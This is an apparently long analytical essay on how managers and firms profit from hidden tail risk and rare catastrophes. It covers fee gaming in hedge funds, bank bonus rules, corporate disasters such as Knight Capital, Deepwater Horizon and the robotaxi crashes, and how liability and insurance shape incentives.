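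A *clawback* lets clients take back fees they have already paid. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) concludes that neither remedy will stop the gaming unless clients can also see the manager's positions and strategies. If a clawback can recover only past fees, a manager whose fund crashes ends up with nothing, which is no worse than never having opened the fund. The lower bound on an imitator's pay therefore still applies.

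Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund is a weaker deterrent than it looks. The contracts Oz sells are fairly priced, so on average his own stake neither gains nor loses money. If he dislikes the risk, he can often cancel it with a private bet in the other direction.

Penalties could exceed past fees, but a penalty large enough to keep out imitators also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose managers must lock up $10 million of their own money for a year and lose it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager who could have earned an extra 10% on that money gives up $1 million, and so won't open a fund for a smaller fee. An imitator who fakes that 10% has a 9.1% chance of losing the $10 million and a 90.9% chance of collecting the fee, and so also needs a fee of more than $1 million to come out ahead on average.

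This result assumes that managers don't mind risk. In practice, the prospect of losing $10 million would deter many imitators who could expect a small profit on average. The argument also leaves out capital gains tax, as Matsushima (2010) points out in *Incentives in Hedge Funds*. If the skilled manager would have paid 30% tax on the $1 million gain, locking up the money costs only $700,000. The imitator would have had no gain to tax, so still needs a fee worth $1 million. A fee worth $850,000 after tax would then attract the skilled manager and keep out the imitator. Matsushima also concluded that the best contract makes managers share losses as well as gains, and that governments should tax their fees more heavily than capital gains. Governments around the world usually kept income tax on these fees low.

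### Paying managers when their skill becomes clear

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) examines how to stop managers from gambling, rather than how to keep unskilled managers out. In their model, managers and clients both learn from results how skilled the manager is, and clients move their money accordingly. A manager can secretly add bets that have no expected gain but temporarily improve the manager's reputation. The manager can choose any bet, but does best by selling disaster insurance and adding some random noise so that clients can't work out what produced the returns.

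Managers are most tempted to take hidden risks if they are impatient, or if they could run a much larger fund just as well, because a better reputation brings them more money to manage. The model also predicts that "fallen stars", managers who looked promising before some disappointing results, are especially likely to gamble.

A common safeguard is the *high-water mark*, under which a manager earns performance fees only after making up for all earlier losses. Makarov and Plantin found that this works if clients leave their money where it is. It generally fails once good results bring in new money, because the manager then gambles to attract clients.

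One solution is a contract whose payment dates depend on the manager's results so far. Gambling can mislead clients only temporarily, so pay is delayed until clients can judge the manager's true skill from the record. The promised pay must also be high enough to keep the manager from leaving for a better offer in the meantime. This works better than a fixed delay, which may be too long for some managers and too short for others.

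Hidden risks can take a long time to appear. A practice that fails once in ten years on average will probably fail within a decade, exposing the managers who use it. But if the annual chance of catastrophe is 2%, a contract that waits for proof of skill might not pay out until after the manager has died.

### Reputation makes it worse

*Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (Di Maggio, 2015) models managers who care about their reputations and finds that this concern may lead them to take more tail risk, even though avoiding disasters would seem to protect their careers. In the model, managers with middling reputations work hard to improve them, while stars exploit theirs. Managers with the worst reputations can't attract money, so they never get a chance to recover.

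Di Maggio then lets managers choose whether to protect their clients against a disaster. If clients would withdraw from every fund after a disaster, a manager gains nothing by having been careful. Clients are especially likely to do this when the disaster is severe and strikes all funds at once. Even if clients would reward the few managers who had prepared, preparing costs money every year and makes a manager look unskilled until the disaster comes. Many clients would leave before then, as they do in Shleifer and Vishny.

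Success can also raise the price of the insurance that a star sells. People who trade with a respected manager worry that the manager knows something they don't, so they demand better terms. In Di Maggio's model, this raises the premium for bearing disaster risk, which makes selling insurance more profitable and further improves the star's reputation.

### What hedge funds earn and what they charge

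Hedge funds seem to earn part of their returns by taking the risk of rare, large losses. Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, studied more than 6,000 funds between 1994 and 2009. They estimated the market's tail risk each month from the most extreme daily losses on individual American shares, then checked which funds lost value when it rose. The fifth of funds most hurt by these rises earned about 6% a year more than the fifth least hurt, after adjusting for the standard risk factors.

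The same funds tended to do badly in successive crises. Among 603 funds that survived the 1998 crisis, each percentage point a fund lost in 1998 predicted a further 0.56-point loss in 2007–08. The most exposed funds tended to be young and to have managers who didn't invest their own money. That fits the theory, since new managers need a good record quickly and have little to lose. But the study doesn't show that these managers deceived anyone. Some clients may have understood the risk and accepted it for the higher return.

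Jurek and Stafford (2013) found in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* that selling put options on a share index accurately matched the risks and pre-fee returns of broad hedge fund indices. Capital Decimation Partners was an exaggerated example, but its strategy resembles what the average client was paying hedge fund fees for.

*The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) estimates what clients of nearly 6,000 hedge funds paid in performance fees between 1995 and 2016. Contracts set these fees at 19% of profits on average, but clients paid $113.3 billion on total profits of $228.2 billion, or almost 50%. In 2008 the funds together lost $147.1 billion before fees, and clients still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees.

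Half of this gap arises because clients can't offset losses in one fund against gains in another. If one fund makes $20 million and a second loses $20 million, a client who owns both has broken even but owes the first manager a $4 million fee. Most of the rest arises when clients leave or managers close their funds after losses. The high-water mark would have let clients recover those losses without paying another performance fee, but they lose that right when they leave or the fund closes.

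Ordinary ups and downs would raise the effective fee even without hidden tail risk. But the study shows how much managers can keep from gains that are later lost. A fund that earns steady profits for years and then collapses is the extreme case, because its clients pay fees on every good year and end up with nothing.

### Structured Alpha

An American subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz sold this kind of risk to more than a hundred institutions, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers, through a group of funds called Structured Alpha. The managers traded options on share indices and told clients they had also bought protection against a crash. The funds lost billions of dollars when markets fell in March 2020.

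In May 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors accused the managers of buying cheaper, weaker protection than they had promised and of altering reports to hide the risk. In one report, they changed a projected crash loss from about 42% to about 4% by deleting a digit. The lead manager had already earned tens of millions of dollars by the time the subsidiary pleaded guilty to securities fraud and Allianz agreed to pay about $6 billion, mostly to compensate investors.

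Foster and Young's remedy of letting clients see what the manager is doing would have required honest reports, which these clients didn't get. The case also shows that a large, regulated parent company can miss a risk in one of its profitable businesses.

### Did bankers know?

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed bankers' pay for encouraging excessive risk. In a report on its losses, which Makarov and Plantin quote, the Swiss bank UBS admitted that its pay system had not effectively distinguished alpha (returns due to skill) from returns that came from cheap funding.

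The top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers came out far ahead even though both banks collapsed in 2008, according to *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010). Commentators had noted that the banks' chiefs lost fortunes in their own banks' shares, and took this as a sign that pay was not to blame. But between 2000 and 2008, the top five at Bear Stearns had taken out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. These sums were well above the value of the shares they had held at the start of the period.

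*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared many more banks and reached a different conclusion. Banks whose chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Large cash bonuses and share options did not predict worse results. Chief executives also lost a great deal of money because they didn't sell their shares ahead of the crisis. If they had knowingly been running a scheme like Oz's, they would probably have sold.

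Both findings can be right. Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives could become rich from a bank that later failed. This gave them a motive to take risks but doesn't prove they acted on it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's evidence suggests that many chief executives sincerely misjudged the danger, as Guttentag and Herring's theory of disaster myopia predicts. Closer alignment with shareholders may also not indicate caution, since shareholders have limited liability and can themselves gain from risk.

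Foster and Young note that a manager who wrongly believes in their own skill exposes clients to the same losses as a con artist does. A bank that promotes whoever has the best recent results will fill its senior jobs with people who took tail risk, knowingly or not.

### Any manager judged on a short record

In a 2005 speech, Rajan extended the argument from hedge funds to the whole financial system. He argued that managers whose pay rises steeply with good results, and who compete with their peers, have a reason to take risks that investors can't see. Because nobody gets much blame for a loss that everyone shares, these managers also have a reason to make the same investments as their peers, so they will tend to fail together.

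The same incentive exists outside finance wherever a manager's term is short compared with the time between disasters. Suppose the risky firm in the running example pays its chief executive 10% of any profit above what the careful firm would make. Dropping the safeguards adds about $7 million to the first year's profit, so the executive gets a bonus of about $700,000. The executive will probably finish a five-year term before any catastrophe happens.

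If a catastrophe takes 99% of the firm's capital, the expected loss is about $2.2 million a year, so nearly a third of this extra profit is payment for tail risk. The remaining $4.8 million is a real improvement in the average return, which Oz does not achieve. The executive can therefore truthfully tell the board that the change is profitable on average, even though it lowers the firm's long-run growth rate.

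### Bonus rules in 2025 and 2026

Regulators responded to the financial crisis by making bankers wait for their bonuses, but the rules now differ widely. European Union law requires banks to defer at least 40% of senior staff's bonuses, and at least 60% of very large ones, usually for four or five years. Banks must also be able to cancel or reclaim bonuses. Britain had stricter rules for its most senior bankers, but in October 2025 its regulators roughly halved the wait for a full bonus, to four years, and let banks pay the first instalments sooner.

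The United States has no general rule requiring firms to defer pay. In 2010 Congress told six agencies to write rules against pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial firms. The agencies published proposals in 2011 and 2016, and four of them proposed a rule again in 2024 without the Federal Reserve or the Securities and Exchange Commission. The six agencies had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025.

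Deferring bonuses is less effective when disasters are rarer. If the annual chance of disaster is 10%, there is a 34% chance of one happening during a four-year deferral. If the annual chance is 2%, this falls to 8%, and extending the deferral to seven years raises it only to 13%. Deferral therefore works much better against loans that go bad within a few years than against the rarest and largest losses. It may still help with those if the danger becomes visible before the disaster and someone is willing to cancel the bonus then.

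American companies listed on a stock exchange do have to reclaim some executive pay under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022. The rule applies when a company has to correct its published accounts and the original figures had led it to overpay executives. Oz's accounts would never need correcting, because his fund really did earn 11.1% in every year before it lost everything.

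## Do firms survive the catastrophes they cause?

Competition can remove a ruinous practice only if the catastrophe ruins the firms that use it. If a catastrophe took 10% of the risky firm's capital instead of 99%, its capital would grow at a compound rate of 11.5% a year, and its owners would have little reason to change. Most evidence on how much firms actually lose comes from the share prices of listed companies.

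### What share prices show

In 1996 Rory Knight and Deborah Pretty of Oxford University studied companies' shares after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. Diamond reports in *Insurance not the disaster cure-all* that one group's shares fell about 5% at first but were 5% above their starting value by the fiftieth trading day. The other group's shares fell 11%, and the loss reached almost 15% over the following year. In *Corporate Catastrophes, Stock Returns, and Trading Volume*, Knight and Pretty (1999) examined 15 major catastrophes and found that insurance made little difference. They thought investors were using the disaster to reassess the managers. Kippenberger (1999) noted in *Measuring the effect* that the disasters at companies that didn't recover had caused many deaths and raised questions about whether management was to blame.

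The contrast between the two groups is less informative than it looks, because the researchers sorted companies by how their shares did afterwards. Pretty later sorted a much larger sample the same way in Aon's *Respecting the Grey Swan* (2021). Across 300 corporate crises over forty years, the 93 "winners" gained an average of 21% within a year and the 207 "losers" lost an average of 21%. But splitting companies into winners and losers would also give averages of plus and minus 21% if their yearly returns relative to the market varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 26%, which is plausible for large companies.

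The average loss over all 300 crises, 8% after a year, is more useful. At the worst point of that year, the average company was down 26%, and 36 of the 300 had lost more than half their value. By the earlier growth calculation, the risky firm could lose 10% of its capital every three or four years and still keep up with the careful firm.

Accidents at chemical plants seem to cost shareholders even less at first. *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) covers 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. Half of them killed or seriously injured someone, and a quarter released toxic substances. On average, the companies lost 1.3% of their market value over the next two days. A summary of the study, *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, 2010), links each death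 or serious injury to a further loss of $164 million, and a toxic release to a further loss of about $1 billion. Investors took time to work out the damage, and six months later, companies whose accidents had released toxic substances were down a further 12%.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, studied 307 attacks between 2005 and 2017 in which hackers took personal data from 224 listed American companies. Share prices fell 0.8% on average over three days, and 1.1% if the hackers took financial information such as card numbers. The researchers estimated that 75 attacks cut market value by $104 billion in total, about a hundred times the direct costs and penalties they could find. That ratio is probably too high, because the 75 include only attacks followed by a fall in the share price, and the researchers had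 cost figures for only 21 of them.

A share price reflects expected future profits, so a fall in the price isn't the same as a loss of capital. But the fall does include the fines and lost customers that investors expect, and these average falls are far too small to ruin a firm.

### Firms without a share price

These studies cover only listed companies, which leaves out many of those most likely to fail. Oxford Metrica's *Protecting Value in the Face of Mass Fatality Events* (2005), another study from Knight's group, started with 22 air disasters, excluded three private companies, six national carriers and one company that had gone bankrupt, and measured how well the remaining 12 recovered.

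The victims in the cyberattack study also tended to be large, profitable and highly valued companies that could afford the losses. The commercial studies of crises have another problem, which is that their sponsors had something to sell. An insurance broker commissioned the 1996 study, and Oxford Metrica thanked Kenyon, a disaster-response company, for supporting work that found airlines using Kenyon did 40% better than the others.

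Small private firms can disappear quickly. Freedom Industries, a chemical distributor in West Virginia, filed for bankruptcy eight days after a leak in January 2014 contaminated the tap water of about 300,000 people and caused harm far greater than the company's worth.

*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* uses 25 years of records for more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon, including small and unlisted ones. Organisations with claims for disabling injuries survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the researchers had expected safer workplaces to last longer. Large, old organisations gained most, while those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. High claims costs were more likely to harm the survival of small, young or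 fast-growing organisations.

The researchers controlled for size, growth and industry, but they couldn't determine why injuries were associated with survival, so the link may not be causal. They also studied ordinary injuries, which are far more common than catastrophes. Still, the pattern fits the arithmetic of growth, in which moderate losses do little to stop a practice that saves money every year.

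Many people also expect a criminal conviction to destroy a company. *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2012) found no listed company that had failed because an American court convicted it between 2001 and 2010. Of the 51 companies in a draft of the study, 36 carried on as before, 11 merged or sold themselves on good terms, and four failed for other reasons, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. However, prosecutors may have offered the most fragile companies settlements instead of seeking convictions.

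Many firms are also never held to account. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only a third of corporate frauds normally come to light.

### How large was the loss, and how soon was it due?

Famous cases show more clearly what a large loss does to a firm. The table shows what a disaster cost each of four companies relative to the company's market value beforehand. The costs are approximate and before tax, and Boeing's excludes fines and lawsuits.

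| Company and disaster | Cost | Market value before | Cost as a share | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | $18.6bn | $240bn | 8% | Stayed independent |
| BP, Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | $65bn | $190bn | 34% | Stayed independent after selling assets |
| Knight Capital, trading error, 2012 | $0.46bn | $1.0bn | 46% | Needed rescue within a week and merged within a year |
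| PG&E, California wildfires, 2015–18 | $25.5bn | $35bn | 73% | Spent 17 months in bankruptcy, then returned |

Boeing's two crashes killed 346 people. On its books, the company had almost no capital to absorb the cost, because it had spent tens of billions of dollars buying back its own shares. It could borrow instead, because it had thousands of aircraft on order and only one large rival. Aon estimates that Boeing lost half its value relative to the market in the year after the second crash. But that year ended on 9 March 2020, during the first coronavirus sell-off, so the crashes themselves probably caused a much smaller loss.

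BP's oil spill followed an explosion that killed 11 workers. Ten days after the explosion, BP had lost about 12% of its market value. Laguna and Capelle-Blancard correctly predicted further losses, and by late June its shares had fallen by more than half. An early estimate in *The market's reaction to unexpected, catastrophic events* put the total cost at almost $54 billion, and BP's own figure later reached about $65 billion. BP suspended its dividend for three quarters and sold oilfields. It also agreed to pay its largest settlement over 18 years, allowing it to pay much of the bill from future profits.

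PG&E, an electricity and gas supplier to much of California, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, two months after its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company came out of bankruptcy in July 2020 with the same network and mostly the same customers, who had no other supplier. Its shareholders kept their shares, but the company issued so many new ones that their stake shrank to a fraction of its former size.

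*Bankruptcy by catastrophes for major multi-nationals* concluded that large multinationals can absorb enormous damage, though there may be a level of financial loss beyond which they fail.

In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstruction of justice for destroying documents about its client Enron. The fine was only $500,000, according to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*, but the firm agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August. About 28,000 people lost their jobs in the United States alone. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Clients pay an auditor for a signature that investors trust, and many of Andersen's clients had left before the verdict.

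### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares, and its software filled orders from other brokers' customers with little human involvement. In the days before 1 August 2012, its staff installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market but missed the eighth, and no second technician checked the installation. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on. The old function no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

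The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Staff had a chance to prevent this because an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and, according to the SEC, the firm did not act on them that day.

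Knight Capital Americas, the subsidiary that did the trading, reported capital of $893 million at the end of 2011, and the error cost about half of that. The risky firm in the running example could recover from a loss of that size, but Knight couldn't survive a week on its own. It had to pay for the shares within three business days, and brokers sent their orders elsewhere because they weren't sure it could pay. A firm that depends on its trading partners' trust can fail well before its capital reaches zero.

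On 6 August, investors put in $400 million in return for preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2012) lists 97.8 million ordinary shares on that day, so full conversion would reduce the existing owners' stake to about 27%. By April 2013 there were 357.9 million ordinary shares (Knight Capital Group, 2013).

Knight had by then agreed to merge with a rival, GETCO, and the deal closed in July 2013. The business carried on, and GETCO and Knight Capital Group (2013) announced that both firms' market-making units on the New York Stock Exchange would trade through Knight Capital Americas, the subsidiary that had made the error. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

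Automation can fail on a smaller scale. In February 2019 a grocery-carrying robot caught fire in a warehouse owned by the British retailer Ocado, and engineers made it worse by turning off the sprinklers for five minutes. The fire destroyed the building and about a tenth of the company's capacity. Insurance was expected to cover the damage, and Ocado's retail sales were growing by more than 10% again that year. The loss was confined to one warehouse, whereas Knight's software could lose money in 154 stocks at once, and the firm had set no effective limit on the total.

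### Three robotaxi firms

In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, Advanced Technologies Group, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving and relied on an employee behind the wheel to step in, but the employee was looking away from the road. Uber stopped testing on public roads and restarted on a smaller scale after nine months.

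At the end of 2020, Uber agreed to transfer ATG to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash probably mattered less to this decision than ATG's annual losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of ATG's engineers moved to Aurora, which began running trucks without drivers in Texas in 2025.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, carried passengers in driverless taxis. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise's federal fines totaled about $2 million, a trivial sum for General Motors. But Cruise stopped its driverless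 service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxis after spending more than $10 billion. It moved the technology and some of the staff into driver-assistance systems for its own cars.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded more slowly than Cruise in 2023 and kept its permits. But in December 2025 it recalled its software after its taxis drove past stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one of them hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Investors still put $16 billion into the company in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion.

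Waymo may have outlasted its rivals partly because it was more careful, but it also had one of the richest and most patient backers in the world, and people tend to credit survivors with good judgement, as Denrell observed. All three companies' work on driverless vehicles continued in some form, and Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars through its app in some cities.

### What happens to the practice

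Sometimes a catastrophe ends both the firm and its practice. OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible that no outside body had certified. The vessel imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the company's chief executive. OceanGate suspended all operations within weeks. No other operator was taking passengers that deep in such a vessel, so the practice stopped too.

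More often, it seems, the firm or unit closes and other firms use its people and assets for the same work. Whole teams of Arthur Andersen's auditors moved to its competitors with their clients, Knight's trading business passed to the merged company, and ATG's engineers went to Aurora. Such a transfer can bring improvements, since the new owner knows what went wrong. But market selection hasn't eliminated a practice that moves to another firm, even if the original firm is gone.

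Large listed companies usually survive. The cyberattack study has the best systematic evidence that some of them also reform. After an attack, companies' boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risks across the firm, compared with the boards of similar companies that had not been attacked. The attacked companies also cut their chief executives' bonuses and replaced some share options with restricted shares, which reward risk-taking less. These are changes in oversight and pay, and they don't prove that engineers work differently.

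Other companies survive and then have another disaster. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people five years before Deepwater Horizon. A PG&E gas pipeline in San Bruno exploded and killed eight people in 2010, eight years before the Camp Fire. In 2015 a mining-waste dam owned by a joint venture between BHP Billiton and the mining company Vale collapsed in Brazil and killed 19 people. Vale promised to dismantle all its dams of the riskiest design only in 2019, after another collapse killed 270. These cases show that a firm can pay billions of dollars for a catastrophe without fixing its causes, although the companies are famous partly because they had repeated disasters, and large companies have more chances for disasters to happen.

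Large firms usually survive the catastrophes they cause, though some reform much more deeply than others. When a firm does fail, its practice often continues elsewhere. Cases where both the firm and the practice end seem rare, but many may be missing from the poor records on small private firms.

Market selection against risky firms is much weaker when firms survive most of the catastrophes they cause. Suppose that, in the competition between the careful and risky firms, only one catastrophe in ten ruins the risky firm and the others cost it little. Its annual chance of ruin then falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that it is ruined in time to save the careful firm falls from about 50% to about 7%.

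### Rescue by the state

Some firms survive because a government thinks they are *too big to fail*, meaning that their failure would do too much damage to everyone else. American International Group, the insurer that had rescued 20th Century after the Northridge earthquake, needed a rescue itself in September 2008. One of its units had sold guarantees on other people's debts, the practice that Rajan had used to illustrate tail risk three years earlier. The American government first lent the company $85 billion and took a stake of almost 80%. Shareholders lost nearly everything, but the banks that had bought the guarantees got their money.

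A rescue like this can encourage risk even if the owners lose their whole investment. Lenders who expect the government to repay them charge a risky firm less interest, which lets it grow faster until a catastrophe happens. If cheap credit raised the risky firm's growth from 12% to 13% a year, it would become nine times as large as the careful firm in about 30 years instead of 34.

Chorowski and Kutner (2021), in *Critical phenomena in the market of competing firms induced by state interventionism*, simulated a market in which the state helps firms at random. The number of surviving firms rose steeply once the chance of help passed about 73%. Close to that threshold, the number fluctuated sharply and the market's average level of technology dipped. A small change in rescue policy could therefore have a large effect on which firms survive. But the simulated firms don't take more risks when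 they expect help, so the simulation can't show whether rescues encourage recklessness.

Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole modeled that incentive in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012). Each bank in the model chooses between keeping a reserve of safe assets and expanding with short-term loans that it may be unable to renew in a crisis. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but a cut helps every borrower and does harm elsewhere in the economy, so it is worth making only if many banks are in trouble. A bank that runs short on its own gets no help. If most banks take the risk, a cautious bank gives up profit to protect itself against a crisis in which the central bank would have stepped in anyway.

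Suppose, in the running example, that a catastrophe hits all users of the risky practice at once and destroys their capital. The government steps in only if they hold more than half of the industry's capital, and it restores half of what they lost. While few firms use the practice, no rescue will come, and any firm that keeps using it is certain to be ruined eventually. Once most firms use it, a user's capital compounds at 10.2% a year, about twice as fast as a careful firm's. The industry can therefore settle into either caution or recklessness, and in both cases a single firm does worse by departing from what the others do.

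Market selection acts most strongly against practices that make many firms fail at once, but governments also find those failures hardest to ignore. If firms can count on being rescued together, they gain by copying one another's risks. A practice may then be safer for each firm because a catastrophe would hit them all.

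## Can liability, insurance or capital rules make firms pay for rare disasters in advance?

A firm can lose no more than it owns. If a catastrophe wipes out its capital, its growth rate is the same whether others lose nothing or a hundred times what the firm was worth. Competition therefore gives firms no reason to prevent harm beyond what they could pay for.

Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. The owners can lose at most $100 million, so their average loss is $1 million a year, while the average harm to society is $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $2 million a year would be well worth buying for society, but it would cost the owners twice what it saved them.

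Owners can often reduce their own share of the loss by putting a dangerous practice in a separate company, because limited liability means they don't have to pay that company's debts. If the risky firm in the running example moves the practice into a subsidiary with 5% of the group's capital, a catastrophe once in fifty years lowers the group's growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year, although outsiders suffer as much as before.

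### Firms that can't pay

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) modelled such a firm in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm and y its assets. Society does best if the firm minimises x + p(x)L, but a risk-neutral firm minimises x + p(x)y because it can't pay more than y.

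In the example, suppose each $1 million a year spent on safety halves the chance of an accident. The first million would reduce expected harm to society by $50 million a year but save the owners only $500,000, so they spend nothing. The best amount for society is about $6.1 million a year. The table shows what firms with different assets would do under two legal rules. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have.

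| Firm's assets | Yearly safety spending, strict liability | Remaining chance of an accident | Yearly safety spending, negligence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| $1bn | $2.8m | 0.14% | $2.8m |
| $5bn | $5.1m | 0.03% | $6.1m |
| $10bn | $6.1m | 0.01% | $6.1m |

The negligence rule works better for the firm with $5 billion because taking proper care frees it from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability more care only makes a payment less likely. Neither rule affects the smallest firm.

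MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that the comparison of the two rules depends on whether care takes effort, as Shavell assumed, or money. If it takes money, safety is slightly cheaper for a firm that expects to go bankrupt, because victims could otherwise claim what the firm spends on it. With accidents as rare as these, the discount is about 1%.

Shavell found that judgment-proof firms take too little care and also take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to bear the full expected cost. They also have little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys cover for $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims.

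### DuPont and the value of delay

Delay can weaken liability much as a lack of assets does, even for a wealthy firm like the chemical company DuPont. DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, and released it around its West Virginia plant for six decades. In 1984 it learned that PFOA had reached the local drinking water. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total at 1984 values. Executives decided to carry on without one, and the company doubled production.

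*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from later lawsuits to calculate whether this decision was profitable for DuPont. It estimates the health damage to 70,000 people near the plant at $369 million in 1984 values, excluding environmental damage. By 2017 DuPont had agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and medical monitoring, but almost all of it came in 2005 or later. Discounted at the 9.8% a year that US Treasury bills paid in 1984, those payments were worth only about $100 million when the executives met.

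The incinerator was worth buying only if DuPont's chance of being caught seemed higher than 19%. If DuPont had had to pay the same dollar amount immediately, a 2% chance would have been enough.

Shapira and Zingales think the executives must have put the chance of getting caught below 19%, because the case against DuPont depended on four unlikely events. For example, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the victims' side, and a West Virginia court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Four independent events with a 50% chance each would all happen only 6% of the time. But that is only the chance of getting caught this way, and there may have been others. It isn't clear from the documents what probability the executives had in mind, but people inside DuPont called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue".

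The delay also protected the executives. By the time the story became public, those involved in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press, and no bonus deferral lasts that long.

### Passing the danger to another company

If liability stops at a company's assets, a large firm can reduce its exposure by paying a small one to do its dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this by studying the rate at which small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. Legal changes in the early 1970s had made firms more liable for illnesses that appear long after exposure to a hazard. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by about 20%. That is a very large effect to attribute to one cause, especially since the decade also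 brought much new safety and environmental regulation.

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, many states introduced unlimited liability for spills. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) reports that the major oil companies then shipped more of their own oil, although observers had expected them to leave shipping to owners of decrepit tankers with nothing to lose.

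Brooks gives an example in which a job is worth 100 if there is no accident, and an accident does 1,000 of damage. High care costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident, while low care costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance. A large firm that does the job itself chooses high care and expects a profit of 79. A contractor with assets of only 500 would choose low care, giving the two firms an expected joint profit of 86, so the large firm hires the contractor. But courts may make the large firm pay whatever the contractor can't. If the chance of that exceeds 70%, the large firm does better to do the job itself. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the threshold falls to 57%. Heavier liability can therefore bring dangerous work back into large firms, provided that courts are likely enough to make them pay what their contractors can't.

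In 1998, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* narrowed the conditions under which a parent company must pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic site. Courts in some parts of the country had already applied a narrow standard, so *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants there with plants whose parents had just gained protection. Over the next five years, the plants with newly protected parents released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. They didn't produce more, but they made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts.

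A study described in the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* associated each extra layer of subsidiaries with 39% more toxic emissions. Companies with dirtier plants may choose to have more layers, so this comparison of company structures is weaker than the preceding evidence.

Governments can also make lenders liable for accidents their borrowers cause. Lenders would then charge dangerous borrowers more interest every year, or refuse to lend until the borrowers improved their safeguards. But a lender who can't observe how careful borrowers are has to charge careful and careless firms the same rate. Higher interest also leaves the owners with less to lose in an accident, which can make them more careless.

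### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is the most direct way to turn a rare loss into a yearly cost. Suppose a catastrophe at the risky firm in the running example costs outsiders five times the firm's capital, and the law requires the firm to insure against that loss. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, a fair premium is 10% of the firm's capital a year. The firm then grows 2% in ordinary years instead of 12% and falls behind the careful firm immediately, so the careful firm no longer has to survive until a catastrophe to get ahead.

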